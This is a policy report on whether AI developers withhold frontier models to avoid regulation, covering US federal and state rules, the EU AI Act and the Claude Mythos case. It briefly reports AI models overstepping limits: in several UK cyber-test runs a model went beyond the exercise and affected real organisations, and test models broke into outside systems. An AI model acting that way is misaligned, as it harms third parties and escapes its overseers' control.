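The White House announced at the start of August that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about a White House briefing on 4 August.

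Sources told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

That request makes sense for a review of what customers will receive, but it means the government's review starts late. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months before releasing it, so a 30-day review just before release would have started after about five months. A model that the company never intends to sell would never be nearly ready for release, so it would not come up for review, however much the company's researchers used it.

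Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and that companies would have to store the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, and notes that earlier governance proposals often overlooked internal deployment. As reported, the word could also mean government reviewers.

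If Nolan is right, the framework directly limits internal use, which none of the state laws does. But the limit would apply only to a company that volunteered its model, and for no more than 30 days. It could also discourage companies from taking part, because researchers who rely on the model for their daily work would lose some or all of their access during the review, while a company that kept its model internal and didn't submit it would lose no working time.

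Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects that a secret rulebook cannot protect the public, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Both views are hard to test without the framework's text. Several bills before Congress would replace the voluntary framework with binding rules.

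In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) adds that the commitment includes board oversight and is voluntary. It may influence how the six companies treat unreleased models, but it creates no legal duty that they could avoid by withholding a model.

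### One model, released or kept

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes a closed model at the start of 2027. Its staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use the model every day. The company either releases it at once or keeps it internal until the end of the year.

| Duty | Released at once | Kept internal for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report (all three states) | Due by the day of release | Not due |
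| Safety framework (California and New York) | Company must publish and follow it | Same |
| Review of risk assessments and safeguards (California and New York) | Before release or extensive internal use, as the framework describes | Before extensive internal use, as the framework describes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (all three states) | Normally every three months | Same |
| Critical incident reports (all three states) | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere | Same |
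| Company disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection (California and Illinois) | Applies | Applies |
| Framework and audit (Illinois) | From January 2028 | From January 2028 |
| Early federal access | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before partners receive the model | Voluntary, with no planned release to count back from |

The two columns clearly differ in only one binding duty. If the company kept the model out of New York entirely, that state's duties for the model would also drop out of the second column.

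In California today, a company that withholds a model avoids publishing a transparency report. It may also postpone the framework's review of risks, if it can argue that its internal use is not yet extensive. Every other duty in SB 53 still applies. Withholding a model therefore avoids far fewer duties than one would expect from the general argument about release triggers, so SB 53 is an unlikely reason to keep a valuable model off the market, especially for a company that already publishes system cards. The loss falls mainly on the public, because the transparency report is the only document SB 53 requires a developer to publish about a particular model, and the summaries of internal use that the developer must still provide are confidential.

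## Whether sharing a model with selected partners counts as release

Sharing a model with a few dozen companies falls between internal use and general sale. Under California's SB 53, giving partners a model for their own work probably counts as deployment. Under the EU's AI Act, the answer depends on where the customers are and hardly at all on how many there are. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026. Its legal status in Europe was unclear for months, although Anthropic does not appear to have been avoiding regulation.

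### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first held a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure, because there were early signs in training that it would be very capable. This was Anthropic's first such review before an internal launch. In later testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

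On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", so Anthropic had kept it internal for less than the six weeks between the internal launch and the announcement.

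Anthropic said it limited access mainly because of the model's hacking ability. It wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, and said it would offer models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards. Its safety policy did not require this restriction. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS acknowledges that sceptics will suspect a publicity stunt but considers it naive to dismiss the warnings. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model, and was the only model to have finished the attack.

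Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The following week the company released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to models including Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still vets applicants, so access remains limited to partners, but the arrangement is much closer to an ordinary sale than April's invitations were.

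### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's definition of placing on the market does not require a developer to offer a model to the public. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include providing access through a programming interface or cloud service and copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. Product law supports this reading. Under UK government guidance on the concept, written before Britain left the EU, an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another right is enough, even without physical delivery. A contract with a single European bank could therefore place a model on the market, even if the developer gave the bank free credits.

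CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption would fit a partner that was testing Mythos Preview itself, but most partners were using it to test their own software. They were using it as a working tool for its intended purpose, even though Anthropic called it a preview. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with it, and many were using it to write the fixes.

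The location of the partners gives Anthropic a better argument. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft and final versions of the Commission's guidelines and finds that the final version ties every example of market placement to the EU market. The launch partners Anthropic named in April were American, and ten days later a Commission spokesman said the company's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. But some of these partners are multinationals with staff in Europe. If one of them let an engineer in Munich use the model, Anthropic would face much the same question as a developer with an office in Dublin.

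One such login would probably not be enough to place the model on the EU market. European Commission slides on EU product rules (2024) describe distance sales in terms of offers targeted at users in the Union, and Anthropic had made its offer to particular American organisations. The Act is more likely to cover the June expansion. Anthropic did not name the countries in its announcement, but supplying the model to even one company for use in the EU would probably have placed it on the market there.

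A developer that wants to exclude Europe also has to control where its partners sell products containing its model. According to PPC Land's summary of the guidelines, when another company builds a model into its own product, the original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If a security company built Mythos Preview into a scanner and sold the scanner in France, Anthropic would remain responsible for the model unless it had explicitly excluded EU distribution, even if it had never dealt with a French customer.

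Mythos 5 is easier to classify than Mythos Preview. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as available to all users at its launch. If that included Europeans, Anthropic had placed the model underlying both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the EU market, because the Commission treats versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. Restricting Mythos 5 to partners would then not have kept it outside the Act. The classification is mainly in doubt for Mythos Preview between April and June, when Anthropic had no public version of either Mythos model on sale.

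The Act might also apply through its clause on output used in the Union. CMS considers it unclear whether the clause would cover a model that Europeans cannot access but that someone uses to hack systems in Europe. In a more ordinary case under Glasswing, a partner in California uses Mythos Preview to write a security patch that European companies install. The patch is output from the model, and its use in Europe is foreseeable. But the clause refers only to AI systems, so even a court that accepted this argument might do no more than apply the lighter duties for systems to the partner's scanning tool.

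### Partners as third parties under SB 53

SB 53 is clearer. Its definition of deployment, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes letting a third party use a model, modify it, copy it or build it into other software. The law sets no minimum number of recipients and does not define "third party", but Apple and JPMorganChase are third parties to Anthropic on any ordinary reading.

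The exception covers access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The UK's AI Security Institute fits it, because the institute received Mythos Preview to find out what the model could do. A bank that uses the model to scan its own code does not, because it is evaluating the code, not the model. Anthropic also wanted to learn from its partners' experience, but it planned to use the findings for the release of future models. That probably does not count, because the exception refers to developing or evaluating "the" model supplied.

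The word "primary" leaves some room for argument. A developer could give its model to ten software companies, ask each for a weekly report on the model's mistakes and call the arrangement a beta test. If the companies also used the model for most of their programming, the developer and the attorney general could reasonably disagree about the arrangement's main purpose. The wording ties the purpose to the act of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's reasons matter more than the customers'. That would make it easier for a developer to claim the exception and harder for the attorney general to disprove the claim.

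Project Glasswing's stated purpose was to defend critical software. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with more than 10²⁶ operations, it had therefore probably deployed the model by 7 April and owed the public a transparency report, even though it withheld the model from everyone but its partners. Publishing that report is the main duty that SB 53 ties to release. Anthropic published the system card, which could serve as the report, on the same day. It had never before published one for a model it was not putting on general sale.

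The timing is less clear, because many partners had been using the model for weeks before the system card appeared. If Anthropic had first asked them to evaluate the model, the exception would cover those weeks. If they were using it mainly to secure their own software, the report was due when they started.

In the voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, partner access is itself the event that matters.

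### The dispute over European access

British officials could test Mythos Preview in April, but EU officials could not. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU was excluded because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. A market release would have placed binding obligations on the company.

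The Commission took a broader view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic had committed to the EU's Code of Practice and was therefore obliged to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 17 April 2026).

Regnier had a point, because the Code's commitment to assess risks starts before a model reaches the market. But Anthropic could keep that commitment without letting a European agency use the model.

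Lucilla Sioli, the director of the Commission's AI Office, was more cautious before a European Parliament committee on 6 May. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli said Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August in order to operate in the EU. She hoped Anthropic would have followed the Code if and when it released Mythos to the general public. Her office had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. Those powers include fines for refusing to make a model available for evaluation, but they apply only to models the Act covers, so the question of whether it covered Mythos would have remained.

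OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access that same month to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, and began contacting member states. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) describes a plan that also covered European businesses and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in appearing more helpful than its rival, but its offer is evidence that the AI Act did not prevent an American developer from sharing a powerful hacking model with Europe.

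Anthropic had other reasons to hesitate. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might want to use only the best outside testers and to limit bureaucracy and the risk of leaks. The UK institute had a record of testing frontier models, while the AI Office was an "unknown quantity". Leaks were a real concern. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

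In late May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The Commission welcomed only "potential future access", according to Reuters (2026). ENISA did not use a Mythos model until September. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier confirming on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to which ENISA still had no access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

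By then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for more than five weeks, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The outcome therefore does not show whether the Act required the company to give access, or whether the Act had ever covered Mythos Preview.

### When the government restricts access

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

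The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could also find them. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* links the order to a vulnerability reported by Amazon, a Glasswing partner.

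The White House then put softer pressure on OpenAI. It asked the company to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some users, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 widely after negotiating with the government, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

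Both restrictions came from the government rather than the developer, so neither is regulatory arbitrage. A request to delay a release leaves staff free to keep using the model, but the export-control order barred foreign employees from using the models even for internal work. Withholding a model from customers would not exempt a developer from such an order. The order did not bar American employees, however, so it could leave a developer using a model that nobody outside the company had.

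Developers also have an indirect incentive to keep a model internal. Outsiders are much more likely to find and report a jailbreak in a model they can use, so a developer that never released its model would be less likely to get an order like the one Anthropic received, though the government could still issue one.

### Whether Anthropic was avoiding regulation

Withholding a model counts as regulatory arbitrage if a legal duty depends on release, the developer would have released the model without that duty, and the developer still uses the model. Only the last condition clearly holds for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had used the model since February, and the company said in the system card that it would keep monitoring how much the model contributed to its AI research.

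The first condition is uncertain. California probably required a transparency report even for sharing the model with partners, and Anthropic published the information. In the EU, limiting access to partners may have postponed duties that a general release would have brought, depending on where the partners used the model. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching those duties until August.

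There is no good evidence for the second condition, and some evidence against it. Just Security points out that no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, so the company was not simply obeying the law. But Anthropic's security explanation fits both the independent test results and its later behaviour. Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, even though a general release in Europe brought the same legal duties in June as it would have in April. A company trying to avoid those duties would have had little reason to accept them so soon.

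Anthropic may have had different reasons for leaving out European organisations in April than for withholding the model from the public. The AI Act may have played some part in the exclusion, but the White House's opposition and Anthropic's concern about leaks are enough to explain it. Another developer could use the same arrangement to avoid European duties by choosing only American partners, prohibiting use in the EU and citing a genuine security risk. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it would otherwise have released the model.

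## When withholding a model would pay

A developer that keeps a model internal avoids some legal duties but gives up what customers would have paid. Complying with the duties that depend on release costs little compared with what a successful frontier model earns, so these duties should rarely change the decision on their own. They could matter if exclusive use of the model became worth almost as much as selling it, or if a regulator could refuse permission to release it.

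### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Suppose customers will pay for a model for T months, until something better replaces it. Four other quantities matter:

- R is what the developer earns each month from releasing the model, after the cost of serving customers.
- E is what it gains each month from withholding the model, because rivals lack it.
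- K is the cost of complying with a rule that applies only on release.
- d is the number of months by which the rule delays release.

The developer's staff use the model whether or not it is released, so the value of internal use cancels out. E covers just the advantage of being the only company that has the model.

Without the rule, the developer releases the model if R is greater than E. With the rule, a developer that complies gains E a month during the d-month wait, then R a month for the remaining T − d months, and pays K. A developer that withholds the model gains E a month for all T months. The rule therefore changes the decision only if (R − E)(T − d) is above zero and below K. If this amount is above K, the developer releases the model despite the rule. If it is zero or negative, the developer had no financial reason to release the model anyway, so withholding it is not regulatory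 arbitrage.

Suppose R = 500, E = 100 and K = 20, in millions of dollars, and T = 6 and d = 1, in months. Releasing the model gains the developer $400 million a month for five months, or $2 billion. Compliance costs $20 million, so the developer releases the model. Withholding it would pay only if compliance cost more than $2 billion, a hundred times as much.

If exclusive use is instead worth 497 a month, release gains only 3 a month for five months, or 15. That is less than 20, so the developer withholds the model. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule changes the developer's decision only when E is between 496 and 500. Above 500, the developer would withhold the model even without the rule.

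A more certain effect of the delay is that it can keep models in internal use for longer, even if nobody tries to avoid the rule. In the first example the developer complies, but its staff still have the model to themselves for an extra month. If the review took three months, the developer would still gain 1,200 by releasing the model, so it would comply, and its staff would have sole use of the model for three extra months.

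The length of the delay depends on the rule. California's SB 53 has no waiting period, and a developer can write the required report while it tests the model, so d may be zero. The voluntary federal review could add up to 30 days, unless the developer fits it into testing it had already planned.

### When a regulator can refuse

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois require a licence to release a model. If a licence were required, a developer could pay for the application, wait for the decision and still be unable to sell the model.

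Suppose the regulator refuses an application with probability q, and a developer that is refused keeps using the model internally. The expected gain from applying is then (1 − q)(R − E)(T − d), and the cost is still K. If q is 0.5, the developer under the rule withholds the model without applying when E is between 492 and 500, a range twice as wide as before.

The range widens much more if refusal also affects internal use. A regulator that judged a model too dangerous to sell might also restrict how the developer's staff used it, as the American export-control order did in June when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models. The value of internal use then no longer cancels out, because applying for approval puts it at risk. The last row of the table assumes that refusal costs the developer a further $500 million.

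| Rule | Values of E at which the rule causes the developer to withhold the model |
|---|---|
| Compliance cost and one month's delay | 496 to 500 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of refusal | 492 to 500 |
| The same, with refusal costing a further 500 | 392 to 500 |

At E = 100, the developer applies in all three cases, but under licensing it has an even chance of being left with a model it can use but not sell. In this example, licensing would keep models internal more often because applications are refused than because developers decide not to apply.

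### Models withheld from Europe

The best data on how regulation affects releases come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its researchers recorded 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

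The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of the 68 delays and non-releases in the dataset, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. The UK has similar data protection law, so the researchers attributed the EU's higher rate to stricter enforcement and slower guidance.

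The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented a release. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months the study covered, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after its data ended. The study therefore can't show how companies behave when they risk a fine under the Act.

The attributions also rely partly on companies' public statements. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release a multimodal version of its Llama model in Europe, though it planned to release it elsewhere. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, according to GPS Daily's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over unpredictable regulation*, and the concern was how to comply with the GDPR. A company that wants a law changed benefits from blaming it, but Meta's statement is still the clearest admission of a regulatory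 motive by a major developer.

The study measures withholding a model from one region, which is a different decision from withholding it everywhere. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe gains almost no exclusivity, because its rivals can use the model in the United States. With E close to zero, the developer compares its European earnings with the cost of complying in Europe. Those earnings can be very small. Meta, for example, had little direct revenue to lose because it let people download Llama's weights for free. A developer that withholds a model everywhere also loses its American earnings, so the same compliance cost is much less likely to be decisive.

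The fall in delays over time is consistent with this. The researchers suggest that it may reflect the companies' change from research organisations into businesses with more reason to sell everywhere, as well as clearer guidance. They found no case in the first five months of 2026 of the four companies delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although several models went only to selected partners.

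John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. That is reasonable for rules that affect access in Europe. But the study cannot show how often regulation leads developers to withhold a model everywhere, because its dataset includes only models that were released to the public somewhere.

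### Other reasons to withhold a model

Researchers who expect developers to withhold their strongest models mostly give commercial reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was to preserve a competitive advantage. Limited computing power came up in ten interviews, and a wish to stop the technology from spreading in six. Avoiding regulation was not among the most common reasons, though the interviews took place before California's governor signed SB 53.

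The competitive advantage of withholding a model would grow if models did more AI research, because release lets rivals speed up their research too. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as its core plan in its share prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company with that plan could come to value exclusive use of a model more than sales. Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that the race to build artificial general intelligence would lead developers to reduce external deployment.

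A chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, many customers would not pay enough to make serving them worthwhile. The comparison probably holds for the most useful experiments but less well for less useful ones, so a developer with plenty of chips would still want to sell access. Shortages have already kept models from the public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a lack of capacity when he said in August 2025, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them".

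Copying is a more direct threat, because a rival can train its own model on a released model's answers, a form of distillation. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained in February of "industrial-scale" distillation by three Chinese laboratories, and observes that the surest protection is to deny them access. It adds that restricting access may also move some customers to the developer's own coding tools, since independent tools, which let customers switch between models, could not include the restricted one.

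Release can also reveal research secrets. Buck recalls that OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason step by step, reportedly because it mistakenly believed other companies already knew the method. But secrecy is hard to maintain, and interview participants expected insiders to leak milestones and companies to boast about them.

Safety has recently become a more prominent reason for withholding models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates about the two companies' unreleased models. Some debates are about whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and others are about whether to train them at all. Employees worried that executives would put profit first and release the models, so in these accounts the commercial pressure is towards release.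 An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is a good objection to internal-only use as a safety measure, since a model that its developer can't control may also cause harm inside the company.

Concern for safety can also explain partner-only access, which Anthropic chose, even when a developer has no regulation to avoid. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare releasing a model to everyone with giving it to defenders first, while attackers remain one generation behind. It runs 150 simulated draws for each step between successive models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, to account for uncertainty. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, and most often for the step to Mythos Preview. This result depends on how the game represents attacks and defences.

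### Revenue, competition and a short lead

The main argument for releasing a model is money, which came up in ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, as often as the shortage of computing power. One participant, a start-up founder, thought secret models were less likely than people assumed, because "holding a model back is expensive" and laboratories have to show investors growing revenue.

Anthropic's finances support the founder's view. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, its cash at $131 billion, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company could afford to withhold one model for a few months, but it could not meet those commitments without selling good models. At the third quarter's rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual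 turnover, or only about eleven days' sales.

Competition makes withholding even more expensive. If a rival releases a similar model first, the developer loses customers and gains less from keeping its own model to itself. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was about 8 points on Epoch's capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The think tank CEPS (2026) points out that withholding a model for safety also works only until open models catch up.

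Four months may understate how long a withheld model would stay unique, because open developers would have no public version to learn from. They also have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, withholding a model would slow them down. But several other American companies are close to the frontier and do not have the same handicap.

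A short lead does not eliminate the revenue from release either. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached frontier-level capability in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that K3 offered no clear economic advantage over its competitors after accounting for speed and token use. Many customers kept paying several times the price of open models for closed ones, partly because switching is costly and partly because some want a supplier they can hold responsible. Use of both open and closed models grew after the release of DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese open model.

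It is less clear how the size of a developer's lead affects the decision. Buck expects a developer that is solidly ahead to feel less pressure to release. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues nearly the opposite, that a company with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that rivals can't match. The two arguments concern different benefits of a long lead, which raises the price customers will pay but also gives the developer time to extend the lead by keeping the model for its own research.

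The strategy Big Technology describes would not necessarily avoid regulation. If customers use a product that runs on the model, the developer has released the model, even if it sells programmers no direct access. The model would stay internal only if the developer used it to write the product's code and ran the product on something else. Big Technology also concedes that withholding would probably wipe out the revenue from direct access as the companies were preparing to go public. Altman has disavowed the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

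### Inferring motive from conduct

A developer that withholds a model to avoid a rule behaves much like one that withholds it for another reason. Either way, it limits access, keeps using the model and gives an explanation that outsiders can't fully check. Safety is the most convenient explanation, because it is often true and the supporting evidence may be too dangerous to publish. A company may also have several motives at once. Mythos Preview was risky, expensive to run and worth protecting from distillation, and each of these would have supported the same restriction.

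Changes in circumstances are more informative. If one motive is decisive, the developer should release the model when that reason disappears.

| Main reason for withholding | Change that should lead to release |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a rule | Lawmakers repeal the rule or grant an exemption |
| Fear of copying | Rivals match the model, or the developer finds a way to prevent distillation |
| Scarce computing power | New data centres open, or the developer makes the model cheaper to run |
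| Safety | New safeguards pass their tests |
| Exclusive research use | The developer loses its lead |

Differences between jurisdictions help for the same reason, but only when a developer withholds a model from some regions and not others, because a model withheld everywhere allows no comparison between jurisdictions.

The timing of releases could also reveal an effect. If developers rushed to release models just before a rule took effect and released fewer afterward, the rule would be a likely cause, but a single company releases too few frontier models a year to show a clear pattern. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra, its largest model, on general sale about five weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. One release is weak evidence of a pattern, but it shows that those powers did not lead OpenAI to withhold the model entirely.

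Internal documents would be the best evidence. A board paper comparing expected revenue with the cost of compliance, or an email recommending that the model be kept for internal use because a duty would then not apply, could show whether the developer would otherwise have released it. Such documents might emerge through a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a regulator's request for information. Public statements are weaker evidence, partly because a company may say different things to different audiences. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", while Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as playing down its willingness to bear such costs.

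There is no public evidence that a developer has withheld a frontier model from everyone to avoid an AI rule. Kwon and Casper identify gaps that would let internal systems escape regulation, but the existence of these gaps doesn't show that any developer has used them. The closest thing to evidence is a prediction in Fortune (2026), made after the US government acted against Anthropic's newly released models in June. The analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research, and the article suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing a model. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 and Astra.

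There is no documented case of a developer withholding a model to avoid regulation, but that is only moderate evidence that the practice is rare. A developer that did this would have little incentive to admit it, and most of the relevant rules are less than two years old. The stronger reason to expect few cases is that complying with current release rules costs little compared with the revenue from a frontier model. That reason would be weaker if a licensing rule put internal use at risk, or if research automation made exclusive use nearly as valuable as sales.

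## What outsiders can learn about an unreleased model

Outsiders can't ask why a developer is withholding a model unless they know it exists. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but before then most of what outsiders learn comes from the developer, either because it chose to publish something or because a law required a report. Release reveals much more about what a model can do than about how its developer uses it, so withholding mainly hides the model's capabilities.

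### What release makes visible

Kwon and Casper point out that releasing a model produces information about it whether or not the developer cooperates. Partner-only access preserves some of this information, but the developer decides who can produce it.

| Source of information | Released model | Partner-only model | Internal-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Any customer | Partners, subject to any confidentiality terms | Staff |
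| Independent tests | Anyone with access | Testers the developer chooses | Testers the developer chooses, if any |
| Press coverage | Journalists can try the model | Partners' accounts and company statements | Leaks, accidents and company statements |
| Rivals' scrutiny | Rivals can buy access | Only if a rival is a partner | Leaks |

Independent testing can still work quite well when only partners have access to a model. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to partners. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The public learned of this serious problem from a government body, which could test the model only because Anthropic had given it access.

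A model with internet access can affect people outside the company even if it is only deployed internally, so Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment produces no external signals at all is slightly too strong. The Anthropic models that broke into three outside organisations during tests included an internal research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without the accident, outsiders might never have heard of that model. But accidents can't replace testing, because outsiders won't learn about a very capable model that causes no visible trouble.

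### Unclear scope and assessment at fixed points

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how laws treat internal use: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points, and unequal information. The dispute over the EU's AI Act and the undefined word "extensively" in SB 53 are examples of unclear scope. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, has a similar problem. It would cover developers whether or not they release a model, but its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

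Assessing a model at fixed points suits a product with stable versions. Customers want the model to behave the same way from week to week, and the developer can test it again with each new version. Inside the company, though, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools, or copy it into several variants.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and keeps adjusting throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed a lot, although the company judged each adjustment too small to report. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by linking reassessment to events, such as giving the model more tools or more computing power to run on. But the developer still judges whether a change is large enough to matter.

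### Asking about a model nobody has disclosed

Unequal information is the most serious of these gaps, because a regulator with the company's information could also tell whether a law applied and notice when a model changed. Normally, an official establishes that a law covers an activity, demands information about it, and then checks whether the company has complied. For an internal model, this process can become circular, because whether the law applies may depend on how much compute the developer used, what the model can do, and what staff use it for. Only the developer has those facts, and the official cannot demand them without first establishing that the law applies.

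The Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials won't request the weights of a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal model for years without complying, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

The problem is probably smaller for the largest developers, because a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's is hard to hide. Officials can safely assume that such a company has models it has not announced and, if they have the legal power, can ask about all of them at once. They could more easily overlook a new company. New York's disclosure statements make that less likely, though they do not list models.

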